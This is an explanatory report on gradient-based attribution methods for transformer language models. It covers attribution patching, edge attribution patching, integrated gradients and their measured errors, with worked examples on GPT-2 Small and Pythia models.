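# Gradient-based attribution in pretrained language models before fine-tuning

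## How gradients assign a model's output to its internal parts

Gradient-based attribution methods use derivatives to score how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to its output. Training a network already requires such derivatives, and computing the scores takes little compute because one run of the network forwards and one backwards scores every part. Researchers use these methods on language models to look for the parts responsible for a particular behaviour, and sometimes to decide which parts to delete or train.

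This report covers base models, which have been pretrained on general text but not yet fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset for a particular task or behaviour). A high attribution score for part of a base model can be interpreted as evidence that the model uses that part now or that fine-tuning will use it later. People easily confuse these two interpretations, partly because closely related derivatives are relevant to both.

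### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates each vector. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, such as from "Colosseum" to the last word of "The Colosseum is in". It also contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by a weight matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each number in the longer list is one neuron's activation.

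Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector and never overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer as a sum:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is the running total at each position. After the last layer, it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added. A normalisation step also rescales the stream between layers, but Barez and colleagues treat this rescaling as roughly a constant factor for a fixed input. Each head's output is a separate term in the sum, so a researcher can alter or delete it and let the rest of the computation run as usual.

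A component is any part of the model that can receive a score, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or a weight matrix. Activations and weights need separate treatment because an activation exists only while the model processes a prompt and varies between prompts, while weights are stored numbers that stay the same until training changes them. An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly each position draws on the others, and the value and output matrices determine what information the head moves between them.

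After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the real text. For a prompt x and a correct continuation of T tokens, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, use the standard form:

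L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this loss over a very large body of text. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning updates the weights the same way, but on different, narrower data.

Attribution explains a single number, called the metric. The metric can be the loss, but it is often the difference between two logits. For example, after "The Colosseum is in", the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" isolates the choice of city from everything else the model computes about the sentence.

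### Gradients and the backward pass

The gradient of a metric m with respect to some number x inside the model is the rate at which m changes when x changes slightly:

∂m/∂x ≈ [m(x + h) − m(x)] / h, for a very small h

If the gradient of the metric with respect to a neuron's activation is 2, raising that activation by 0.01 raises the metric by about 0.02. If an activation is a vector, its gradient has one such rate for each entry.

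Backpropagation computes these rates in one backward pass, whereas nudging each number in turn would take a separate run for every one. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026), a set of Stanford teaching slides, works through the example f = (x + y) · z, with x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. The forward pass computes x + y = 3 and then f = −12. The backward pass starts from f and reaches the multiplication first, where the rate for each factor is the value of the other factor, so the sum x + y gets a rate of −4 and z gets a rate of 3. The addition leaves the rate unchanged, so x and y both get the −4 already computed for their sum.

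A transformer is a much longer chain of the same kind. At every operation, the backward pass multiplies the rate arriving from above by the operation's local rate, then passes the product down to the next operation. It goes through every activation and weight between the metric and the initial token vectors, so a single pass computes all their gradients. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, however many components are scored. Training requires only the gradients of the weights, but researchers often keep the gradients of the activations as well for attribution.

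### Ablation, and four scores that stand in for it

The direct way to find out whether a component matters is to remove it. In an ablation, a researcher replaces the component's activation, lets the rest of the model run, and records the change:

effect = m(intact model) − m(model with the activation replaced)

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average activation over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes mean ablation as slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a neuron's activation is close to 5 on every prompt, the later weights are fitted to that value, and setting it to zero can severely disrupt the output for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Activation patching is more selective than either method. It uses the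 same component's activation from another prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", so that the landmark changes while the language and the type of question stay fixed.

All of these interventions require at least one run of the model per component. They also show only the effect of removing one component alone. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, ablating one changes nothing, so a sweep over single heads will miss both.

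Gradients offer four common substitutes.

The size of the gradient with respect to an activation, |∂m/∂a|, measures how sensitive m is to small changes in the activation around its current value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) classify this as local attribution in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The score does not include the activation's distance from zero, so a neuron that is inactive on a prompt can still have a large gradient. Taking the absolute value also discards the direction of the effect.

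Gradient times activation, a · ∂m/∂a, estimates the effect of zero ablation. It assumes that the gradient at the current activation stays constant down to zero, and multiplies that gradient by the activation. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between local sensitivity and contribution with a toy model in which final capital equals 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, but if 100,000 goes into the first and 1,000 into the second, the contributions are 105,000 and 10,000, so the investment with the smaller gradient contributes more. For attention heads, Bansal and colleagues multiply the head's output by the gradient of the loss, take the absolute value and average over a dataset. A high score therefore marks a large estimated effect, whether helpful or harmful.

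Gradient times a difference of activations replaces the distance to zero with the distance to the component's value on a second prompt:

score = (a on prompt 1 − a on prompt 2) · ∂m/∂a

This method estimates the results of activation patching, so Nanda calls it attribution patching. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A component with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however large its gradient. If both prompts are in English, for example, the method misses components that register the language. Scores can be added within a layer, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Adding the scores of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 is not valid in the same way, because the later head's activation depends on the earlier one's.

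The size of the gradient with respect to weights belongs to a different family. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, computes it for a component with N weights W as

G = average over batches of ‖∂L/∂W‖ / √N

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares, and dividing by √N keeps large matrices from winning by bulk. Ye describes the quantity as sensitivity to changes in the parameters, as distinct from a direct contribution to the output. The arithmetic bears this out. A weight's gradient is the activation coming into it times the gradient at its output, so the weight's own value enters only indirectly. There is a further trap. At a minimum of the loss the average gradient is zero for every weight, including those the model could not do without. Ye's score avoids collapsing to zero there because it averages sizes batch by batch, and individual batches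 pull the weights in different directions even when the pulls cancel overall.

### A product of two activations

When a metric is the product of a large number and a tiny one, the tiny one gets the large gradient. If m = a × b, with a = 3 and b = 0.1, the gradient for a is the value of b, 0.1, and the gradient for b is the value of a, 3. Ranked by raw gradient, b scores thirty times higher than a. Lin (2021) lists this among the unintuitive effects of backpropagation in a set of course slides.

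Ablation gives a different result. Setting either a or b to zero takes m from 0.3 to 0, so the two parts matter equally in this sense. Gradient times activation matches the ablation result exactly, giving 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for a and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for b.

The two scores sum to 0.6, although there is only 0.3 to divide between them. Each score correctly predicts the effect of removing one part while keeping the other, but the parts interact, so removing both lowers the output no more than removing either one. Integrated gradients, another method that Ancona and colleagues compare, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual values. If both values rise together from zero, the method gives each part 0.15, and the scores sum to 0.3. That suits someone dividing up credit, but it would mislead someone deciding which part can safely be removed, because removing either one lowers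 the output by the full 0.3.

Transformers contain many such products, and the problem is worse when both factors depend on the same input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives an example in which a query and a key are both computed from the same upstream number X. With X = 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. The gradient for X is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so gradient times activation gives 360, but removing X would lower the product by only 180. The score of a single component is therefore twice as large as it should be, whereas in the simpler example only the total was. The paper's correction halves the gradient at each place where a transformer multiplies activations together: query by key, attention weight by value, and the gate inside the MLPs of many recent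 models. *MambaLRP* (2024) derives the same doubling for the gates in Mamba, an architecture without attention.

### Present use and future use

So far the raw gradient looks like the worse score when ablation is the standard. A small extension of the example shows what else one might want to know.

Suppose both activations come from one input, x = 2, through separate weights: a = w · x with w = 1.5, and b = v · x with v = 0.05. Training the weights to increase m gives a gradient of 0.2 for w and 6 for v. One training step of size 0.01 moves w from 1.5 to 1.502 and v from 0.05 to 0.11, so a barely moves, from 3 to 3.004, while b more than doubles, from 0.1 to 0.22. Almost all of the change went into b, although the model depended equally on both parts before training. The raw gradient was therefore a good guide to where the first training step would go, even though it was a bad guide to the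 effect of removal.

Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, call the two quantities necessity and plasticity. Necessity is the rise in loss from bypassing a layer of the pretrained model. Plasticity is the size of the update that fine-tuning makes to the layer's weights. They define both for whole layers, but the distinction also applies to heads and neurons. Whether layers with high necessity also have high plasticity has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the definitions.

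Future use of a component can mean that fine-tuning changes its weights or that the fine-tuned model comes to rely on it, and neither implies the other. In the example, m is about 0.66 after the training step, and removing either part now reduces it to zero. The model has come to rely more heavily on part a, although a's weight hardly changed. The same can happen in a transformer when training changes an early layer and the new signal then passes through an unchanged head in a later layer.

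A gradient on the base model also gives only an initial estimate of how fine-tuning will affect each component. Fine-tuning usually takes many steps, the gradients change after each, and common training algorithms rescale every weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) argues, more fundamentally, that methods for dissecting a model can find only abilities it already has. If the task is entirely new to the base model, there is no mechanism for it yet, and ranking components by their present contribution gives little indication of which ones will take on the task during training.

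People still want the answer before fine-tuning, partly because scoring a base model takes a few passes over some data, while fine-tuning it in several ways and comparing the results takes several training runs. A record of the base model also helps determine afterwards whether fine-tuning built a new mechanism or only made more use of an existing one.

The most direct use of attribution scores is in choosing what to train. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common practice of locating the components behind a task and training only those, in the hope of preserving the model's other abilities. This is static localization when the scores come from the base model alone. It assumes that the components the model uses for the task before fine-tuning are the ones it will need afterward. If unrestricted fine-tuning would have moved the task to different components,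 the procedure freezes the ones the task needed.

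## Attribution patching on a name-completion task in GPT-2 Small

Training only the components that a base model already uses for a task requires finding those components first. Researchers developed much of the gradient method for doing this on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 base model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, mostly using one artificial task about names. The results that established the method date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, but other researchers had already traced by hand which of its heads perform the task, so the gradient scores could be checked against their findings. Nobody fine-tuned the model in these experiments, so the scores are evidence only about which components the base model already uses.

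### The task and the known circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 Small prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so they called the task indirect object identification. A simple rule solves it: list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other.

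They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Researchers call such a set of components, together with the connections between them, a circuit. Its main parts, in rough order of operation, are:

- Previous-token heads, which act at the word after the first "John" and record there that "John" came just before.
- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads, which act at the second "John" and register the repetition. Induction heads rely on the record that the previous-token heads left.
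- S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which carry this information to the last word and steer later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads, which copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.
- Negative name mover heads, which push against the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Finding the circuit took many rounds of intervention and a lot of human inspection.

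### Activation patching, one run per activation

Nanda used a pair of prompts that differ in one word. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which calls for "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave the bag to" in the second half and calls for "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. Activation patching then goes as follows:

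1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place, such as the output of one head at the last word, insert the activation from the clean run. The later layers compute their outputs from the altered value.
4. Compare the metric with its value in step 2, then return to step 3 for the next activation.

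Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a common scale:

effect = (patched metric − corrupted metric) / (clean metric − corrupted metric)

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. A patch can have an effect near 0.5 without transferring any useful information. For example, if the metric is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a patch that damages the output and leaves both names equally likely brings the metric to 0, which is an effect of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

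Nanda first patched the whole residual stream, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, patching restored "Mary" only when applied at the second subject, where the prompts differ. Around layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads, the effective position moved to the last word and stayed there. The experiment locates the information about which name is repeated but doesn't identify what the model computes from it. Heads that carry the name itself to the last word could produce the same result as heads that carry the fact that it is repeated.

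Results from a single pair of prompts also depend on the particular names used. "John" is the more common word, and a fixed bias in GPT-2 Small raises its logit by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of the logit difference on these prompts. Nanda averaged over each pair and the same pair with the clean and corrupted prompts swapped, so that the bias cancels.

### The linear estimate

Attribution patching replaces step 3 with a calculation. Let m(a) be the metric on the corrupted prompt when the chosen activation has the value a. Activation patching measures m(a_clean) − m(a_corr). A Taylor expansion around the corrupted value gives

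m(a_clean) = m(a_corr) + (a_clean − a_corr) · ∂m/∂a + terms in higher powers of (a_clean − a_corr)

with the gradient taken at a_corr. Dropping the higher powers leaves

patching effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corr) · ∂m/∂a

This is the effect before rescaling. For a head's output, both factors are vectors, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. All the gradients come from the same unaltered corrupted run, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score any number of activations. Together, these passes take about as much compute as four forward passes.

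Nanda estimated how much computation attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model with 48 layers of 25 heads each. On a 100-token prompt, patching every head at every position separately takes 48 × 25 × 100 = 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of four, about 30,000 times fewer. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter. That first sweep takes 1,200 forward passes, about 300 times as many as attribution patching. Individual neurons are far more numerous than heads, so the case for using attribution patching is stronger for neurons.

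### Where the estimate matched and where it failed

Nanda ran both methods on the name task in GPT-2 Small and plotted the results against each other. The results agreed well for the outputs of attention heads, for the queries, keys and values inside them, for the attention patterns (the weights with which a head draws on each position), and for the outputs of whole layers other than the first MLP. The estimates were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP, but they recovered the broad outline of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. These results come from one task and a small set of prompts, in a project that Nanda describes as incomplete.

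The main explanation offered is that a linear estimate works for small changes, and one head's output is a small part of the residual stream, while a patch to the stream replaces everything at that position. Large changes are especially hard to estimate because the normalisation step between layers divides the stream by its own size. For example, if a stream consists of two numbers, −3 and 4, its length is 5. Normalisation scales it to length 1, so if the metric is the first number after scaling, it starts at −0.6. Patching the first number from −3 to 3 raises the metric to 0.6, a change of 1.2. The gradient at the starting point is 0.128, so the estimate is 6 × 0.128 = 0.77, about a third too low. If the patch raises the first number by only 0.1, the estimate is 0.0128 and the true change is 0.0130.

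Nanda expected attribution patching to work almost perfectly on the residual stream near the last layer, since little computation remains before the logits, but found that normalisation made it inaccurate. If a patch changes only the length of the residual stream vector, the gradient-based estimate of its effect is zero.

Nanda thinks attribution patching fails at the first MLP for a different reason. In GPT-2 Small, this layer seems to act as an extension of the token's initial vector, and later layers use its output where one would expect them to use that vector. Tokens are separate items in a vocabulary of about 50,000, so going from "John" to "Mary" is a jump, and there is no particular reason to expect the slope at one to predict the value at the other.

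Nanda also guessed, with limited evidence, that the estimate would be most accurate near the output and in circuits that mostly move information between positions. He expected it to be less accurate in circuits with many MLPs in sequence, or with an attention weight that starts near 0 or 1 and changes a lot. Later researchers measured these errors in larger models and proposed corrections.

### What the prompt pair and the metric cancel

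Both prompts are in English, call for a name, and contain the same two names. GPT-2 Small needs this information to answer "Mary", but the components that process it have nearly the same activations on both prompts, so they score close to zero. Actual activation patching also gives zero when the activations are identical, because the swap changes nothing. The estimate is then correct, even though removing the component might ruin the answer.

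The previous-token heads are part of the circuit, but they score exactly zero at the word after the first "John". Each position in GPT-2 uses information only from itself and earlier positions, and the two prompts are identical up to the second clause, so the heads' activations at that word are identical too. Wang and colleagues detected these heads because they took their replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which changed the early positions as well.

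The logit difference also cancels the machinery that decides a name should come next, since that raises "Mary" and "John" equally.

This cancelling is intentional when studying a circuit, because any prompt activates many circuits at once and a closely matched pair of prompts isolates one of them. It is less desirable when the scores are used to choose which components to train, because fine-tuning may well depend on components that both prompts use.

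Heimersheim and Nanda list other corrupted prompts and the other parts of the mechanism that each one reveals. In this table, the clean prompt has the names in the order "John and Mary … John".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Who the indirect object is, and its place in the first clause | Both the name and the position of the indirect object |
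| Mary and John … Mary | Who the indirect object is, but not its place | The name alone |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name is repeated | The detection of a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and the repetition | All the components specific to the task |

They recommend narrow changes for exploring, because these identify what each component tracks, and broad changes for confirming that a proposed circuit is complete. Such pairs are easy to write for sentences from a template. In *CircuitKIT*, a software library for finding and using circuits, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) call writing these pairs the practical bottleneck for ordinary datasets, and think it has largely confined the method to a few standard tasks.

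Zhang and Nanda tested how much the results of activation patching itself depend on the corruption method and the metric. They corrupted the second subject either by swapping in the other name or by adding random noise to the token's initial vector, patched each head over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With the swap and the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, both negative name movers and one of the two induction heads, but only one of the three name movers. When they used the swap with the probability of the correct name as the metric, they also missed one of the negative name movers. With noise and probability, they detected none of the name movers and measured a negative effect for a duplicate-token head that actually helps. They suspect that the noise puts the model in states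 that never occur on real text, and they recommend the swap.

Every head that activation patching detected belonged to the known circuit, but even the best of the tested settings missed most of the name movers, the heads that write the answer. A gradient method that reproduced activation patching perfectly would miss the same heads.

Probability is a poor metric partly because the effect of a logit change on it depends strongly on the starting probability. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The logit difference goes up by 2 in both cases.

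### Sufficient and necessary components

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching, which they call denoising and noising, and stress that one isn't simply the reverse of the other. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

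An example with two components, a and b, shows why. Suppose each has the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the output depends on both being present, it behaves like a AND b, which is a × b. If either is enough, it behaves like a OR b, which is a + b − a × b. Patching a alone changes the output as follows.

| Output | Clean a into the corrupted run | Corrupted a into the clean run |
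|---|---|---|
| a AND b | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| a OR b | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

Patching in only one direction can miss both components of a pair. If the model needs both components to produce a behavior (AND), denoising either one alone doesn't restore the behavior, because the other is still corrupted. If either component is enough (OR), noising one alone has no effect, because the other still produces the behavior.

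Gradients reproduce all four entries exactly. The gradient on the clean run estimates the effect of noising, and the gradient on the corrupted run estimates the effect of denoising. For AND, the gradient with respect to a is b, which is 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run. For OR, it is 1 − b, which is 0 on the clean run and 1 on the corrupted run. The estimates are exact because the output is linear in a when b is fixed. Even with exact estimates, attribution patching misses the same components as the kind of patching it approximates.

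Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it. Noising finds the neuron, the head and the initial vectors of both words.

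The name movers in GPT-2 Small also behave something like an AND, because their attention depends both on which name is repeated and on where the names stand in the first clause. Nanda's pair of prompts keeps the first clause fixed, so only the repeated name differs and one patch at the last word can restore the answer. If the corrupted prompt were unrelated text, both inputs would be wrong, and patching either one alone would not restore the answer. A well-chosen pair makes the problem closer to linear, which also improves the gradient estimate. OR cases also occur in real models, where some heads back up others.

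### From components to connections

A list of important heads doesn't show which heads feed into which, so researchers treat the model as a graph. Each head and each MLP is a node, and each edge is the contribution of one node's output to a later node's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, so patching each one separately takes a lot of compute even in a model this small.

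*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for circuits by patching. Its algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards. At each node, it replaces the contribution of each incoming edge, one at a time, with its value from a corrupted prompt. It then uses KL divergence to measure how far the reduced graph's predictions are from the intact model's. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge. Conmy and colleagues tested it on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

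Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced this search with a gradient estimate, which they called edge attribution patching:

score of an edge = (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂m/∂v

Here e is the contribution that travels along the edge, and v is the total input to the receiving node on the clean run. One backward pass is enough for all the edges because the residual stream is a sum. A change in any one contribution changes v by the same amount, so all the edges into a node share the same gradient with respect to v. Nanda had used the same idea earlier for pairs of heads. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top k. The score uses the change in e from the clean run to the corrupted run, so it estimates the effect of noising.

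Syed and colleagues used metrics such as the logit difference. KL divergence, which ACDC uses, wouldn't work here. On the intact run, the divergence from the intact model is at its minimum of zero, so all its gradients are zero and every edge would score zero.

"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" tests edge attribution patching on the name-completion task, on a task about years, and on completing Python documentation in a small four-layer model, using the circuit found by hand as the correct answer for each. As a method keeps more edges, it recovers more of the circuit but also includes more edges from outside it. The area under the curve relating these two rates measures how well the method separates the circuit's edges from the others. Edge attribution patching had the largest area on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third.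 On average, edge attribution patching did best, and it used a small fraction of the compute.

Surprisingly, attribution patching beat an algorithm that really patches, though it only approximates patching. Accuracy can't explain this. On the documentation task, where Syed and colleagues compared the scores with real patching edge by edge, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as they should have been. Some of the worst errors were on edges that come straight from the initial token and position vectors. But inaccurate scores can still give a useful ranking if the important edges land near the top. On the name task, only six edges from outside the known circuit had scores larger than 0.25 in absolute value. The signs also made sense. Scores for edges from name movers were mostly negative, since corrupting these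 edges lowers the logit difference, and scores for edges from negative name movers were mostly positive. For the earlier heads in the circuit, the scores centred on zero.

The test is also weakened by the imperfection of circuits found by hand, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. Wang and colleagues had checked their circuit by removing the same heads from it and from the full model, which should hurt both equally if the circuit is complete. For the worst sets of heads they found, the gap between the two logit differences reached 3.09, so the full model was using something that the circuit left out. An edge that counts as a mistake in the comparison could therefore belong to the real mechanism. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* argues that a circuit should be judged by whether it still performs the task after every edge outside it is ablated, rather than by its overlap with a known circuit.

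Edge attribution patching has remained a standard tool. Ten of the 13 discovery algorithms in the library that Seth and colleagues released in 2026 belong to the edge attribution patching family. The library's recommended default uses integrated gradients between the corrupted and clean activations.

Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, which a researcher should test by checking the highest-ranked components with real activation patching or a stricter intervention. False positives do little harm because this check removes them, but an important component with a low score never gets checked. Syed and colleagues suggest a similar approach, using gradients to discard most edges and ACDC to search the rest. On the documentation task, this combination did better than gradients alone. *AtP* (2024) also proposes attribution patching as a filter to run before activation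 patching, and identifies two kinds of failure that cause it to miss important components.

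## Errors of the linear estimate, measured in models up to 9 billion parameters

Nanda's comparison on GPT-2 Small suggested that attribution patching is accurate when a patch changes little and unreliable when it changes a lot. Other researchers have since compared the gradient estimate with activation patching in much larger models. They found some large errors, identified the causes of several, and proposed fixes that help a lot on some tasks and very little on others.

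### Saturation and integrated gradients

Suppose a metric m rises with an activation a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat, so that m = min(a, 1). Patching a from 2 to 0 lowers m from 1 to 0, a true change of −1. The gradient at a = 2 is 0, so attribution patching estimates a change of −2 × 0 = 0, even though the metric depends entirely on this activation. Researchers call this problem saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes as a flattening of the model's output around the input.

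Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this same function as a counterexample to plain gradients. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from the old value a to the new value a′:

score = (a′ − a) · average of ∂m/∂a over all points between a and a′

In the example, the gradient is 0 as the activation falls from 2 to 1, and 1 as it falls from 1 to 0. The average is 0.5, and −2 × 0.5 gives the correct effect, −1. When only one activation moves, the method gives the exact effect, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total rise or fall. When several activations move together, their scores add up to the total change, as they did for the product a × b, where each factor received 0.15.

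In practice, the average uses a few points. With five evenly spaced points from 0.4 to 2, the gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so the score is −0.8.

Following a separate path for each component takes a lot of compute. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) calculate that Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt with ten points per head. One task would take about 25 days on a single GPU.

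*Have Faith in Faithfulness* avoids this cost by moving everything along one shared path. Its method, EAP-IG, is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients:

score of an edge = (e_corr − e_clean) · average of ∂m/∂v over five blended inputs

As before, e is the contribution carried by the edge and v is the total input to the receiving node. The method blends the initial token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, because there is no word halfway between "John" and "Mary". It uses five inputs, ranging from mostly corrupted to fully clean, so it can score any number of edges with five forward and backward passes. Blending also makes KL divergence usable as a metric, because its gradient is no longer zero on a blended input.

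EAP-IG moves all edges at once along a shared path, so its scores include interactions between components, whereas activation patching moves one edge and holds the others at their original values. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with true patching effects, always higher than that of plain edge attribution patching. But their errors weren't consistently smaller, and over the full list of edges the plain method matched the true ranking better. EAP-IG generally did better only among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for building a circuit.

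### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

*AtP* describes two ways attribution patching misses important components, based on tests in the Pythia base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the largest model, many of the missed components were queries and keys, and patching them often changed a head's attention weights a lot. The softmax function that produces these weights flattens out near 0 and 1, so a head is saturated when it already puts nearly all its weight on one position.

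When attention covers only two positions, the weight on the first depends on the difference between their attention scores. If patching a key moves that difference from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The gradient at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, more than 40 times too small.

The repair computes the new attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. The score is the true change in the attention weights times the gradient of the metric with respect to those weights. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes, because recomputing attention weights doesn't require running any later layers.

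The second failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, it gives −0.999, and the estimated total is 0.001, a hundredth of the true value.

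The second repair, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer to break up such cancellations, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then adds up the absolute values of the scores and divides by the number of layers minus one, because blocking the component's own layer always removes the direct effect. In a 12-layer model where the indirect effect runs through a single later layer, blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Blocking any of the ten other layers leaves 0.001, and blocking the component's own layer leaves 0. The result is 1.01 / 11, or about 0.09. Its closeness to the true 0.10 is partly luck, but it is large enough to get the component checked.

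Some evidence suggests that cancellation causes these misses. GradDrop improved the estimates for three neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects had been badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused the miss, it must have been between two indirect routes.

*AtP* compares methods by how many forward passes they need to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by activation patching. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that doesn't use gradients, such as patching random groups of components together. AtP*, which adds both repairs, did better still. The plain method was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages from a text corpus, so its success doesn't depend entirely on carefully matched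 pairs. Averaging over many prompt pairs reduced the benefit of GradDrop, since effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another.

*AtP* describes a statistical check for components that still have low scores. A researcher patches many random subsets of these components and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect among the low-scoring components.

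### The second-order correction

*AtP* tests how well the estimates rank components, and presents no evidence on how close they are to the true effects. Zhang and Wang measure that directly. If δ is the change that a patch makes to an activation, then

true effect = δ · ∂m/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives showing how each entry of the gradient changes with each entry of the activation. If the activation is a single number, the middle term is half the second derivative times δ². The remainder grows with the cube of δ, so for small patches most of the error is in the middle term.

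The Hessian-vector correction adds the middle term to the estimate. The Hessian for one head's output in GPT-2 Small has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, but the correction doesn't require computing them all. The method takes the dot product of the gradient and δ, then differentiates it to get Hδ. Taking the dot product of Hδ and δ gives δᵀHδ. On Pythia-410M, the corrected estimate took 2.8 times as long as the plain one.

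The reliability score compares the correction with the estimate:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |δ · ∂m/∂a|

A score close to 0 means that the correction would hardly change the estimate, and a score around 1 means that the correction is about as large as the estimate. Computing the score requires no activation patching.

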